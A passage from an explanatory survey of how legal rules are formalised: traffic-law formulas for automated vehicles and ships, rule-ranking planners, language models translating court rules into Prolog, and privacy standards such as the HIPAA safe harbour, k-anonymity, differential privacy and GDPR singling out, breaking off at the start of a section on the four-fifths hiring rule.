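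| Suddenly slows down or stops | The front vehicle brakes at up to 10.5 m/s² | The researchers |
| Sufficient distance | A version of the safe-distance formula with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² | The researchers |

Maierhofer and colleagues call these numbers "user-defined", so anyone who applies the formula can change them. At 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind a car travelling at the same speed, their values give a safe gap of about 9 m. Rizaldi and colleagues give an example with a reaction time of one second and braking of 8 m/s² for all vehicles, which makes the gap 25 m. The earlier Responsibility-Sensitive Safety example gave 58 m. German legal commentaries cannot settle which distance is right, because they give no fixed distance and their only test is whether the driver behind could stop in time on that road surface at those speeds.

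The formula also differs from the researchers' own wording, which excuses a driver when the cut-in caused the short gap. The formula excuses every short gap to that vehicle for three seconds, even one the driver creates by speeding up. If the other car straightens while straddling the line and then turns in again, the formula counts a second cut-in and restarts the three seconds. Both are cases of under-restriction, which an engineer could remove by adding conditions.

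### Overtaking rules in a proof assistant

The Munich work on traffic law began with *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*. In it, Rizaldi and Althoff wrote some of the Vienna Convention's motorway rules in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that helps people construct mathematical proofs and checks every step. They argued that a car cannot be responsible for a collision if somebody has proved that it always obeys the rules. As with RSS, courts would have to agree.

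Lawyers had a larger part in the later study of German overtaking rules by Rizaldi and colleagues. Two of its eight authors worked at a research centre for robot law at the University of Würzburg, and the study includes a legal analysis based on commentaries and court decisions. This analysis changed how the researchers translated the StVO's rule that a driver who pulls out must not endanger anyone behind. Courts let the overtaking driver cause a following car to slow down, provided that car can do so safely. The researchers therefore translated "endangered" as failing to keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind, rather than as making it slow down at all.

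They then proved that their distance checker approves a gap exactly when no collision follows in their model of two braking cars. The proof covers the case where the rear car brakes harder than the front one, in which comparing where the two cars stop is not enough. Isabelle generated the monitoring program from the verified definitions, but in the test the program calculated with rounded numbers instead of exact ones.

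After overtaking, a driver must return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". The researchers wrote this rule as "always, the car begins to return if and only if it is safe to return". When they tested their formulas on a simulated drive by an automated controller, the drive satisfied the other overtaking rules but failed this one, because the car did not start back at the first safe moment. The drive passed when they weakened the formula to "always, if the car begins to return, it is safe to return".

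But a car that stays in the left lane forever also satisfies the weaker formula, which requires only that any return be safe. A time limit would keep more of the original rule, for example "always, if it is safe to return, the car begins to return within 5 seconds". Rizaldi and colleagues mention logics with time limits as a way to relax the rule, though someone would have to choose the limit.

Their program counts a manoeuvre as overtaking only if the car leaves its lane, passes and comes back. Under the weaker formula, a car that passes and stays on the left is therefore exempt from all the overtaking rules, including the one about endangering traffic behind. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) avoids this gap by following German court rulings that count passing alone as overtaking, and by requiring a safe distance to the rear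 at every lane change.

Esterle and colleagues also took a number from case law. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and a court had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. They had no figure for cars, so they used the one for trucks. None of them was a lawyer, and they say that legal experts still need to verify their analysis.

A later paper from Althoff's group, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff), covers junctions that have traffic lights, signs or neither.

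### What recorded traffic shows

Once the rules are formulas, a computer can check them against recordings of human drivers. Maierhofer and colleagues did this for more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it throughout |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
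| No passing on the right | 99.17% |
| No impeding the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| All the rules tested | 36.56% |

Every vehicle also obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and clearing a lane for emergency vehicles, but the situations in which drivers break these rules did not arise. Most drivers broke exactly one rule, usually the one on distance or speed. The rates in the table imply that fewer than 2 per cent of vehicles broke more than one, so a reckless minority does not explain the low rate of compliance with all the rules.

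Esterle and colleagues studied merging traffic in Germany and China. German drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8 per cent of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4 per cent. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left an unsafe distance to the vehicle behind. The 8 per cent is consistent with the motorway study, in which 37 per cent of vehicles broke the distance rule, because the 8 per cent is a share of time and the 37 per cent includes every vehicle that broke the rule at least once.

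These rates can mean that people drive badly or that the formula is wrong. Esterle and colleagues treated a violation rate near 100 per cent as a sign of an error in the formula and used the recordings to correct their predicates. Comparing formulas with recordings is a useful check, but a formula adjusted until most drivers pass has the same weakness as RSS values fitted to recorded driving.

Strict numbers probably do not explain the violations in the motorway study, since a required gap of 9 m at 90 km/h is very short. But the same formula requires 42 m when a driver at 126 km/h approaches a car at 90 km/h, so a driver who comes closer before pulling out to overtake breaks the rule even if the lane change is smooth. A police officer might ignore that moment, as the words "as a rule" allow, but the operator "always" permits no exceptions. A literal translation can therefore be stricter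 than the code as people apply it, even with lenient numbers.

This strictness may cause few problems for a self-driving car on an open motorway. Maierhofer and colleagues expect automated cars to obey the rules without disturbing traffic because they react faster than people. Merging is harder, since a car that refuses a quarter of the gaps human drivers accept may wait a long time.

Other rules become pointless when a machine follows them literally. McLachlan and colleagues cite rule 161 of the British Highway Code, which tells drivers to use all their mirrors throughout the journey. A car whose sensors cover the area directly behind it gains nothing from mirrors. They also ask who should make sure children keep their seat belts fastened when there is no driver, a question only legislators can settle.

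### When rules conflict

Some traffic rules conflict as written. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others merge one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that the StVO does not make the second rule an exception to the first. Courts often divide the blame after a crash at such a merge, so their rulings do not help software decide beforehand which car should go first.

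Other conflicts come from the situation, as when a car can avoid a crash only by crossing a solid line. Writing an exception for every such situation is usually impractical. Engineers instead rank the rules and have the car choose the plan that least violates them, given their ranking. This method is called minimum-violation planning. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes one form of ranking, the rulebook, which lets a car break a less important rule to satisfy a more important one.

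Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when a load falls from a truck 20 m ahead. Even if the car brakes at once at 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop. The opposite lane is empty, and the rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, avoid crossing the solid line and avoid delay.

| Plan | Speed at impact | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 32 km/h | 0 m | – |
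| Swerve widely | No impact | 1.5 m | 0 s |
| Brake and swerve narrowly | No impact | 1.0 m | 4 s |

The planner compares the plans on the most important rule first, which eliminates braking in lane. It then compares the other two on the second rule and chooses the narrow swerve. The 4-second delay does not count against this plan, because the planner considers delay only when plans tie on every more important rule.

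A common alternative is to weight each violation, add up the points and pick the action with the lowest total. With 1 point per km/h of impact, 40 points per metre over the line and 1 point per second of delay, braking in lane scores 32 points, the wide swerve 60 and the narrow swerve 44, so the car would brake in lane and crash. An engineer could raise the weight for impacts, but at any weight a gentle enough crash would still score lower than crossing the line. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, object that suitable weights vary greatly between situations and are hard to tune.

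A planner that ranks violations also needs to measure them. Signal temporal logic gives each formula a score instead of true or false. A car that is 8 m short of its safe gap might score −8. The usual score for an "always" rule is its worst score during the drive, so following too closely for one second counts the same as doing so for ten seconds at the same distance. Halder and colleagues therefore propose a measure that includes how long a violation lasts. To compare plans quickly, they round each violation to a grade and combine the grades into a single number with the most important rule first, just as the hundreds digit in a number outweighs the tens digit.

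Their example is a broken-down vehicle that blocks the lane. Under their ranking, the best plan is to leave the lane, pass the vehicle and return. But a ranking that always puts progress above lane-keeping would also let a car cross a solid line to pass a vehicle that has stopped to turn left. German courts forbid this, according to rulings collected in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* by Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026). The order of two rules can depend on why the road is blocked, so the ranking needs its own exceptions.

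### Rules that the law leaves unranked

Ranking every rule also means deciding questions that legislators left open. The collision regulations for ships (COLREGS), for example, set out duties between two vessels at a time. A ship that is being overtaken must keep its course and speed. The same ship must turn to give way to a third vessel crossing its path from the right. The regulations put avoiding a collision above the rules for particular encounters, but they do not specify which of these two duties takes priority. This now matters in practice because an international code adopted in 2026 requires autonomous ships to obey COLREGS.

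*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) orders the rules only partially. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some more important rule. In the paper's example, two robots meet in a narrow corridor. Avoiding a collision is the most important rule. Below it are keeping enough clearance and staying inside the permitted area, neither of which ranks above the other. A plan that causes a collision is therefore worse than any plan that avoids one. But squeezing past inside the area is neither better nor worse than leaving the area to gain clearance, so the law, as formalised, permits either.

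Manufacturers can add preferences of their own, such as saving fuel, ranked below the legal rules. Lercher and colleagues model an encounter as a game and look for equilibria, which are combinations of plans in which no vessel can do better by changing only its own plan. They prove that adding preferences can remove equilibria but never create new ones, so a manufacturer cannot use its own preferences to make an illegal outcome acceptable.

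For every rule broken in seven encounters of two to four vessels, it could be shown that either rules of higher or incomparable priority forced the violation or no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the rule. This makes a decision easy to audit, but only against the written priority ordering. Seven encounters is a small sample, and a court might still find that the ship chose the wrong one of two incomparable duties.

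### Language models as translators

Translating a whole traffic code by hand takes experts years, so researchers have tried using language models. Zin and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line and asked it to translate each one into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. They tried three methods and judged by hand whether each program ran and kept the rule's meaning.

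| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Rules rewritten in simplified, logic-like English, with 19 examples | 11 of 20 |
| Rules in ordinary English, with 19 examples | 12 of 20 |
| Instructions to work in four stages, with no examples | 15 of 20 |

In the four-stage method, the model first identifies who must or must not do what, and under which conditions. It then describes the road scene, including unstated facts that the rule depends on, such as that a line separates two lanes. Next it writes the logic, and finally it presents the result with an explanation that a person can check. The method succeeded on only three more rules than the one using ordinary English, and it failed on one rule that both simpler methods handled correctly.

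Many errors concerned how the parts of a rule fit together. For a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, the model working from ordinary English wrote "and" instead of "or". All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line, because none represented the narrowness as the reason for the ban. The model also tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, since Prolog has no built-in operators for time. It handled many exceptions correctly but did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

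The model left vague terms undefined. It would write a predicate called "safe distance" without giving a number, which codifies the rule but does not concretise it. A newer model may make fewer mistakes with "and" and "or", but it cannot extract a number that the traffic code does not contain. Human programmers also encode the same speed law in different ways. A wrong translation can run without errors, so someone who knows the law has to read all twenty programs to find the five that are wrong.

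Formal rules can instead serve as a check on a language model. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a language model to propose a ranked list of driving actions, such as braking while staying in lane. A program turns each proposal into a temporal-logic formula, adds the formalised traffic rules and calculates which positions the car could reach without hitting anything or breaking a rule. If no such position exists, the program rejects the action and tries the next. If every action fails, the car follows a fail-safe plan. The guarantee depends on correct predictions of how other vehicles will move and on people having translated the traffic rules correctly.

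## Anonymous data: lists of identifiers, k-anonymity and differential privacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover anonymous data, so an organisation may store such data indefinitely, use them for any purpose and pass them to anyone without consent. US health-privacy law likewise puts no restrictions on de-identified records. Under both laws, the target rule is that released data must not identify people. Whether a hospital's published patient records identify anyone depends on what strangers already know about the patients, and the hospital cannot measure that knowledge the way a self-driving car can measure its distance to the vehicle ahead.

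Deleting names does not make data anonymous. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) recount the best-known demonstration, from 1997, in *Anonymization*. A Massachusetts insurance agency had released state employees' medical records without names, addresses or social security numbers. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor's record by matching the remaining postcodes, birth dates and sexes with a voter register. Computer scientists call such details quasi-identifiers because each is harmless alone but together they can identify a person.

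### The HIPAA list of identifiers

*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the US safe harbour for patient records to Sweeney's findings. The safe harbour is one of two routes to de-identification in the privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. Under the other, expert determination, a suitably qualified person examines the data and finds that the risk of identification is very small. Under the safe harbour, the publisher removes eighteen listed kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and most locations more precise than a state. The publisher must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

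The list of identifiers is a bright-line rule. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) points out that following the list lowers a publisher's legal risk because the law itself sets it. The expert applies a standard, and what the expert should require depends on the data and the setting.

Removing the identifiers from a table mostly means deleting columns. Doctors' notes are harder to clean, because a name or date can appear anywhere in the text. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites a test in which 14 clinicians searched 130 notes for identifiers. The least successful found 63 per cent of them and the most successful 94 per cent. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), dictionary-based tools found 97 per cent of the names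 in a set of nursing notes, but a neural model that had not trained on notes from that source found only 39 per cent. A hospital that runs such software therefore cannot assume that it has removed every identifier on the list.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether notes still identify patients after a standard program has removed the listed identifiers. They collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital and cleaned them with a program called Philter. They then simulated an attack in four steps:

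1. Train a language model on cleaned notes to predict six facts about each one: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area is richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note.
2. Use the model to predict these facts for patients it has not seen.
3. Search a patient database for everyone who matches the predictions.
4. Pick one of the matches at random.

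This attack had at most a 0.34 per cent chance of picking the right patient, or about 1 in 290. An attacker who ignored the notes and guessed the most common value of each fact had at most a 0.0091 per cent chance, or about 1 in 11,000.

The predictions of the patient's borough show where the information comes from. The scores below range from 50 (guessing) to 100 (perfect prediction).

| What the model reads | Score |
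|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0 |
| The diagnosis only | 58.6 |
| The cleaned note | 78.4 |
| The original note | 82.8 |

Removing the identifiers lowered the score by only 4.4 points. Jiang and colleagues explain that a patient's life shapes both the listed identifiers and the rest of the note. For example, a note that mentions pregnancy and a love of dressage suggests a woman from a wealthy area, even without a birth date or postcode.

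The 0.34 per cent could overstate the real risk, because the simulated attacker had a database that contained every patient, which few real attackers would have, and because Philter may have missed some identifiers. It could also understate the risk, because the attacker chose at random among the matches, whereas a real one could narrow them down with social media, and because the language model had only 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

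Jiang and colleagues multiply their rate by the urban population of the United States and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. This step is doubtful because more people match the same six facts in a larger population, which lowers the chance of picking the right one. Their estimate of roughly 170 people in a hospital collection of about 51,000 patients is easier to defend. HIPAA sets no numerical limit to compare it with, since the expert route requires only that the risk be "very small" and the list requires no estimate.

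The safe harbour therefore assumes that outsiders can rarely identify people from the data that remains after the listed identifiers are removed. Language models weaken this assumption, but the list has not changed in response. Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn't a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026) makes a similar point about companies that have long treated data without names and email addresses as safe to share and sell.

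### k-anonymity

Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in 1998 to stop attackers from matching records with public registers. A table is k-anonymous if every row has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 other rows. The publisher achieves this by deleting exact values or replacing them with broader ones. The publisher releases only the last three columns of the following table.

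| Patient | Postcode | Age | Released postcode | Released age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10115 | 34 | 1011* | 30–39 | Asthma |
| Ben | 10117 | 38 | 1011* | 30–39 | Diabetes |
| Carla | 10245 | 52 | 1024* | 50–59 | Migraine |
| David | 10247 | 57 | 1024* | 50–59 | Migraine |
| Eva | 10249 | 51 | 1024* | 50–59 | Migraine |

The smallest group has two rows, so the release is 2-anonymous. A neighbour who knows Ben's age and postcode can narrow his record down to the first two rows but cannot tell which is his. Eva's group is larger, but she has less protection because everyone in it has migraine. A neighbour who knows her age and postcode learns her diagnosis without finding her row. Two refinements of k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness, add conditions on the diagnoses within each group.

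European regulators took a favourable view of the method. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the EU's data-protection authorities, published an opinion on techniques for making data anonymous. *Design and evaluation of a data anonymization pipeline to promote Open Science*, which describes a system for sharing COVID-19 data, lists the three risks that the opinion tells publishers to address:

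- **Singling out**: somebody can isolate the records that identify a person.
- **Linkability**: somebody can connect two records about the same person or group.
- **Inference**: somebody can deduce a person's value for one attribute from other attributes, with significant probability.

The Working Party concluded that singling out is no longer a risk under k-anonymity. This makes sense if singling out means pointing to one row of the released table, because every row matches at least one other. Public bodies have turned the method into a numerical test. Finland's health-data authority requires k = 5, according to *Utilization of anonymization techniques to create an external control arm*, and the US Department of Education calls a group of three the absolute minimum in its guidance.

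But k-anonymity protects people only if the publisher has correctly guessed which attributes outsiders might know. Publishers can do this for a table with a postcode and an age, but not for one with hundreds of film ratings or a record of someone's movements. Researchers have re-identified Netflix subscribers by comparing the company's supposedly anonymous ratings with reviews on a public website. In one set of location records, four places and times were enough to pick out 95 per cent of people.

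*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) shows that k-anonymity can fail even if the publisher treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier. Publishers want useful data, so their software tries to hide no more than it must. If Anna and Ben had lived in the same postcode, the software could have released it in full. The asterisk therefore reveals that their postcodes differ. Cohen proves that such inferences can recover a large part of what the publisher tried to hide, provided the software generalises along a fixed hierarchy and never generalises more than necessary. The second condition limits the result in practice, because Cohen knew of no common software package that guarantees it, and he left tests on actual packages for later.

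Cohen also attacked a real data set, the records Harvard and MIT had published of students on their online learning platform, EdX. Experts had first made the records k-anonymous, with k = 5, to comply with student-privacy law. Using LinkedIn, Cohen identified three students and showed that thousands more were potentially vulnerable. Some defenders of k-anonymity had dismissed earlier attacks by saying that the data had been improperly prepared, but experts following strict rules had prepared this data set.

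### Differential privacy

Publishing totals instead of individual records can also expose people. *Privacy* (Nissim, 2021) describes an attack on the published tables of the 2010 US census. The attackers reconstructed the sex, race, ethnicity, location and approximate age of 71 per cent of the population from the tables alone. They then matched these details with commercial databases and correctly re-identified 52 million people, or 17 per cent of the population. An earlier estimate had put the risk of re-identification at 0.003 per cent.

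Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much any one person's record can affect what the publisher releases. It applies to the procedure that produces the release, called a mechanism, rather than to the released data. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets x and x′ that differ in one person's record and any set T of possible outputs,

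Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If it is 0, the output does not depend on anyone's record and is useless. Larger values allow more accurate results but weaker protection. Researchers have since adapted this kind of guarantee to copyright, to limit how closely a model may copy.

The usual way to meet the inequality is to add random noise. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes, and an attacker already knows whether each patient except Ben has it. Forty of the others do, so the true count is 41 if Ben has diabetes and 40 if he does not. The hospital chooses ε = ln 3, about 1.10, and adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. On average this moves the count by 1/ε, or about 0.9.

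If Ben has diabetes, the published figure will be 41 or more half the time. If he does not, the noise must add at least 1 for the figure to reach 41, which happens with probability ½ × e^(−ε), or one time in six. A figure of 41 or more is therefore three times as likely if Ben has diabetes, and this ratio is e^ε. An attacker who initially put the chance that Ben has diabetes at 50 per cent can raise that estimate to at most 75 per cent, and one who started at 1 per cent can raise it to only about 3 per cent.

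Gadotti and colleagues report that Cynthia Dwork and Adam Smith proposed ln 3 as an upper limit for safe values. Many publishers exceed it by a wide margin, as some of the releases in the review show:

| Release | ε | Factor e^ε | How far an even chance can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Proposed upper limit | 1.10 | 3 | 75% |
| Israel's Ministry of Health | 9.98 | 21,600 | 99.995% |
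| International Organization for Migration | 12 | 163,000 | 99.999% |

The last column gives the worst case, in which the attacker knows everything in the data set except one fact. Real attackers know less, and experiments suggest that even a large ε blocks many attacks. For example, the method that reconstructed the 2010 census does not work on the 2020 census, which the Census Bureau protected with differential privacy. But the researchers who tested this could not rule out other attacks, because the Bureau's ε was large. The inequality provides enough assurance only when ε is small, so a publisher who uses a large ε has to show by testing that the release withstands attack.

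Noise also makes small counts unreliable. An error of about one hardly matters in a count of 41 patients with diabetes, but it can change a count of one patient with a rare disease to two or zero. A strict privacy limit may therefore stop researchers from studying small groups.

### Predicate singling out

Cohen and Nissim (2019) asked in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* whether these methods meet the GDPR's requirements. The regulation mentions singling out only once, in an explanatory note (Recital 26), as one of the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. To make "singling out" testable, they had to define a successful attack.

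They began with a predicate, a yes-or-no condition such as "born on 15 March". Write p(x) = 1 if the condition is true of record x and p(x) = 0 if it is false. The predicate isolates someone in a data set of n records if it is true of exactly one:

p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(xₙ) = 1

The condition applies to the original records, so the attacker can succeed even if every released row has an identical copy. The reading under which k-anonymity is safe differs mainly in applying the condition to the released records.

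No publisher can prevent isolation completely, because an attacker can isolate someone by luck. In a data set of 365 random people, "born on 15 March" is true of exactly one with probability

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 0.37

An attacker can isolate someone, meaning find a condition that exactly one record meets, without looking at the release. Cohen and Nissim therefore take account of how specific the condition, or predicate, is. Its weight w is the probability that a random member of the population meets it. In a dataset of n records, a blind guess of weight w isolates someone with probability n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1). For 365 records and a condition that only one person in a million meets, such as "a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March", this probability is about 0.04 per cent. An attacker who succeeds 10 per cent of the time with conditions that rare must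 have learned something from the release.

The definition makes this exact. Suppose someone draws the records x₁, …, xₙ independently from a population, the mechanism releases M(x), and the attacker A uses the release to choose a predicate p = A(M(x)). The mechanism prevents predicate singling out if, for every attacker,

Pr[ w(p) is negligible and p(x₁) + … + p(xₙ) = 1 ] is negligible

where "negligible" means that a quantity shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other such power as the data set grows.

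Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy meets this definition. A predicate that isolates one record but is true of almost nobody in the population is a form of overfitting, in which a statistical model captures accidents of its data instead of general patterns. Earlier work had shown that differential privacy limits overfitting, because no single record can influence the output much.

k-anonymity does not meet the definition. Suppose an attacker has a release with dozens of columns and takes a group of five matching rows. The description they share is so detailed that it fits almost nobody else in the population. Suppose also that the original records contain full birth dates, while the release shows only the year. The attacker adds the condition "born in the first six days of the month", which is true of about one person in five. The combined predicate is even rarer than the description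 alone, and it isolates one of the five people with probability 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. For larger groups the figure approaches 37 per cent, which is still far above a baseline close to zero. With Cohen's later method, which exploits what the software reveals by hiding as little as possible, the probability can approach 100 per cent.

### Releases that are unsafe together

A publisher that checks each release separately may still expose people, because attackers can combine releases. Suppose Ben also visits a second clinic, which publishes its own 2-anonymous table. The diagnoses in his group are asthma and diabetes in the first table, and diabetes and a broken arm in the second. If both tables show the same diagnosis for him, anyone who knows he visited both places can work out that he has diabetes.

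Predicate singling out has the same weakness. A single exact count, such as the number of people with diabetes, does not allow it. The count can take only n + 1 values, so a random guess would be right once in n + 1 attempts. Seeing the count can therefore improve an attacker's chance of success by a factor of at most n + 1, and a negligible chance multiplied by n + 1 is still negligible. But each further count multiplies this limit by n + 1 again. Cohen and Nissim prove that a collection of counts can allow an attacker to isolate one record almost every time, even if the number of counts grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of n.

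They also construct two mechanisms that each prevent predicate singling out when used alone, but not when used together. The first releases a secret key computed from part of the data. The second encrypts one person's record with the same key and releases the result. Anyone who has both outputs can decrypt the record. Nobody would publish data this way, but the 2010 census involved about 7.8 billion published statistics, according to Honaker, Nanayakkara and Vadhan (2025), in *Privacy Law & DP*, so the result about counts is more worrying.

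Nissim notes that any definition of singling out that accepts exact counts will have this problem. A publisher needs a way to add up the risk from all its releases, and differential privacy provides one. The total privacy loss is at most the sum of the separate values of ε, so two releases at ln 3 can together multiply an attacker's odds by up to nine. An organisation can set a limit on the total in advance and stop publishing when it reaches it. This works only if it counts every release, and some organisations set no overall limit. Google, for example, published mobility statistics during the COVID-19 pandemic with a limit on each release but none on the total.

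### Legal theorems about the GDPR

Nissim uses the term "legal theorem" for a claim about the law that rests on a mathematical proof together with a legal argument. Here the legal argument is a chain of two implications:

1. If data are anonymous under the GDPR, nobody can single people out in the sense that the law intends.
2. If nobody can single people out in that sense, nobody can do so in the narrower sense of predicate singling out.

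Preventing predicate singling out is thus necessary for anonymity, and k-anonymity does not prevent it. This gives the theorem that k-anonymity does not prevent singling out as the GDPR requires, and the corollary that it does not meet the regulation's standard for anonymity. The same applies to ℓ-diversity and t-closeness. Differential privacy does prevent predicate singling out, but that does not establish that it makes data anonymous under the GDPR.

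To support the second implication, Cohen and Nissim made their attacker weaker than the one legislators probably had in mind. The attacker sees only the release and has no voter register or LinkedIn profile to compare it with. The records are independent random draws from a population, so nobody can learn about one person from a relative's record. To protect people against all attackers, a method must at least protect them against this one.

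A regulator also cannot use the proof that differential privacy passes the test to choose ε for a data set of a given size. The proof covers any constant ε, including values like 12, because it concerns what happens as the number of records grows without limit.

### A sufficient condition for student privacy

Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy*, made the opposite choices because they wanted to show that a method complies with a law. They worked with the US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which protects school records. FERPA is a better starting point than the GDPR because its regulations describe the attacker. Information is protected if it would let "a reasonable person in the school community" who has no personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances identify a student "with reasonable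 certainty".

They turned this description into a game, in which the attacker sees the output of a computation on school records and tries to learn something about a student. Wherever the law is unclear, the game favours the attacker. For example, schools may publish "directory information", which the law defines loosely as details whose disclosure would not generally be harmful. In the game, the attacker decides which details count as directory information and is given them. The attacker may also know the school's demographics and facts about particular students. A probability distribution represents what the attacker does not know. To win, the attacker has to do better than someone who never saw the output.

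Nissim and colleagues prove that no attacker can gain much in this game if the computation is differentially private. Because the game probably sets a stricter standard than the law, they conclude that differential privacy satisfies FERPA under a large class of reasonable interpretations. They do not claim it is the only method that does.

| | GDPR theorem | FERPA theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker in the model | Weaker than the law probably assumes | Stronger than the law probably assumes |
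| Type of condition | Necessary | Sufficient |
| What a proof can establish | That a method does not comply | That a method complies |

Both models simplify the law, but each errs in a direction that does not undermine its conclusion. This partly answers the objection that nobody can be sure a formalisation is correct. The researchers need only a reading of an ambiguous phrase that is certainly too weak or certainly too strong, not the correct one. Lawyers can still dispute whether a model is as weak or as strong as its designers believe.

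The FERPA theorem does not settle the choice of ε either, because its formal definition has its own privacy-loss parameter. Someone still has to decide how much an attacker may gain before identification becomes "reasonably certain". Modelling a stronger attacker than the law requires also leads to over-restriction, because a school may have to add so much noise that it cannot publish useful figures about small groups of students.

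### Objections and European practice

The GDPR theorem contradicts the Working Party's opinion, which held that singling out is not a risk under k-anonymity but said only that it "may not" be one under differential privacy. Nissim rejects the response that the regulators' opinion defines what the law means and that the mathematicians must therefore have modelled the wrong thing. If that were so, k-anonymity would prevent singling out by definition, whatever an attacker achieved, and the claim for it would be impossible to refute. He wants legal claims about privacy methods to be open to mathematical disproof. He hopes that the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in 2018, will reconsider the opinion, but acknowledges that it may not.

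Gadotti and colleagues object more specifically that some of the results assume an attacker who knows exactly how attributes are distributed in the population, and that the predicates can be "unnatural". In the example of the five matching rows, an attacker who adds a condition about the day of the month may isolate one of the five people but learns nothing new about any of them. Most people would not call this identifying someone. This objection applies less to Cohen's stronger attack, which recovers attributes that the publisher meant to hide, but that attack still requires knowledge of the population.

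They also object that the theorems concern mechanisms, while the GDPR's test is whether particular data are anonymous in a particular context. For example, officials publish exact vote counts for local elections, which are not differentially private. If a candidate receives no votes, everyone learns that the candidate's spouse voted for someone else. Yet few people would want the GDPR's rules on personal data to apply to election results. The GDPR theorem withstands this objection if one reads it only as refuting the general claim that making data k-anonymous makes them anonymous. It does not show that every k-anonymous table identifies people, so a publisher may still be able to defend a specific table by testing it against realistic attacks.

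The Court of Justice of the European Union has also held that whether data are personal depends on context. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), it ruled that the numerical internet addresses a website records are personal data if the website's operator has legal means of obtaining the visitor's name, for example through the internet provider. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it ruled that data under a pseudonym can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

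Under these rulings, the same table can be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another, even though k is the same. A publisher that relies on k-anonymity therefore has to consider who will receive the data and what else they can obtain. Differential privacy with a small ε makes this unnecessary because its limit applies whatever the recipient knows, but it adds more noise than is needed when the recipient is trustworthy.

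## Fair hiring: the four-fifths rule

Unlike the European regulators who endorsed k-anonymity, the US agencies that issued the four-fifths rule for employment warned from the start about its limits. They said it did not define discrimination, but software developers later used it as if it did.

The target rule comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to requirements that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had a significant relation to job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.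 Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A case proceeds in three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

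Suppose a warehouse requires applicants to lift 30 kg, and women pass at a lower rate than men. The requirement is probably job-related if the workers often lift boxes of that weight. A rejected applicant could still win by proving that a 20 kg test would select equally good workers at no extra cost. Selection rates matter only for the first step, which is showing that the requirement disproportionately excludes women.

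### The 1978 guideline

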